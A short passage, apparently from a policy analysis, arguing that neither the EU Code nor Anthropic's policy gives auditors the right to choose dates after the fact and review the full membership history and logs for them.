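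For the checks described above, an auditor would need the right to choose dates after the fact and see the complete membership history and logs for those dates. Neither the EU Code nor Anthropic's policy grants that right. Some contracts between developers and evaluators may go further, but most are private.
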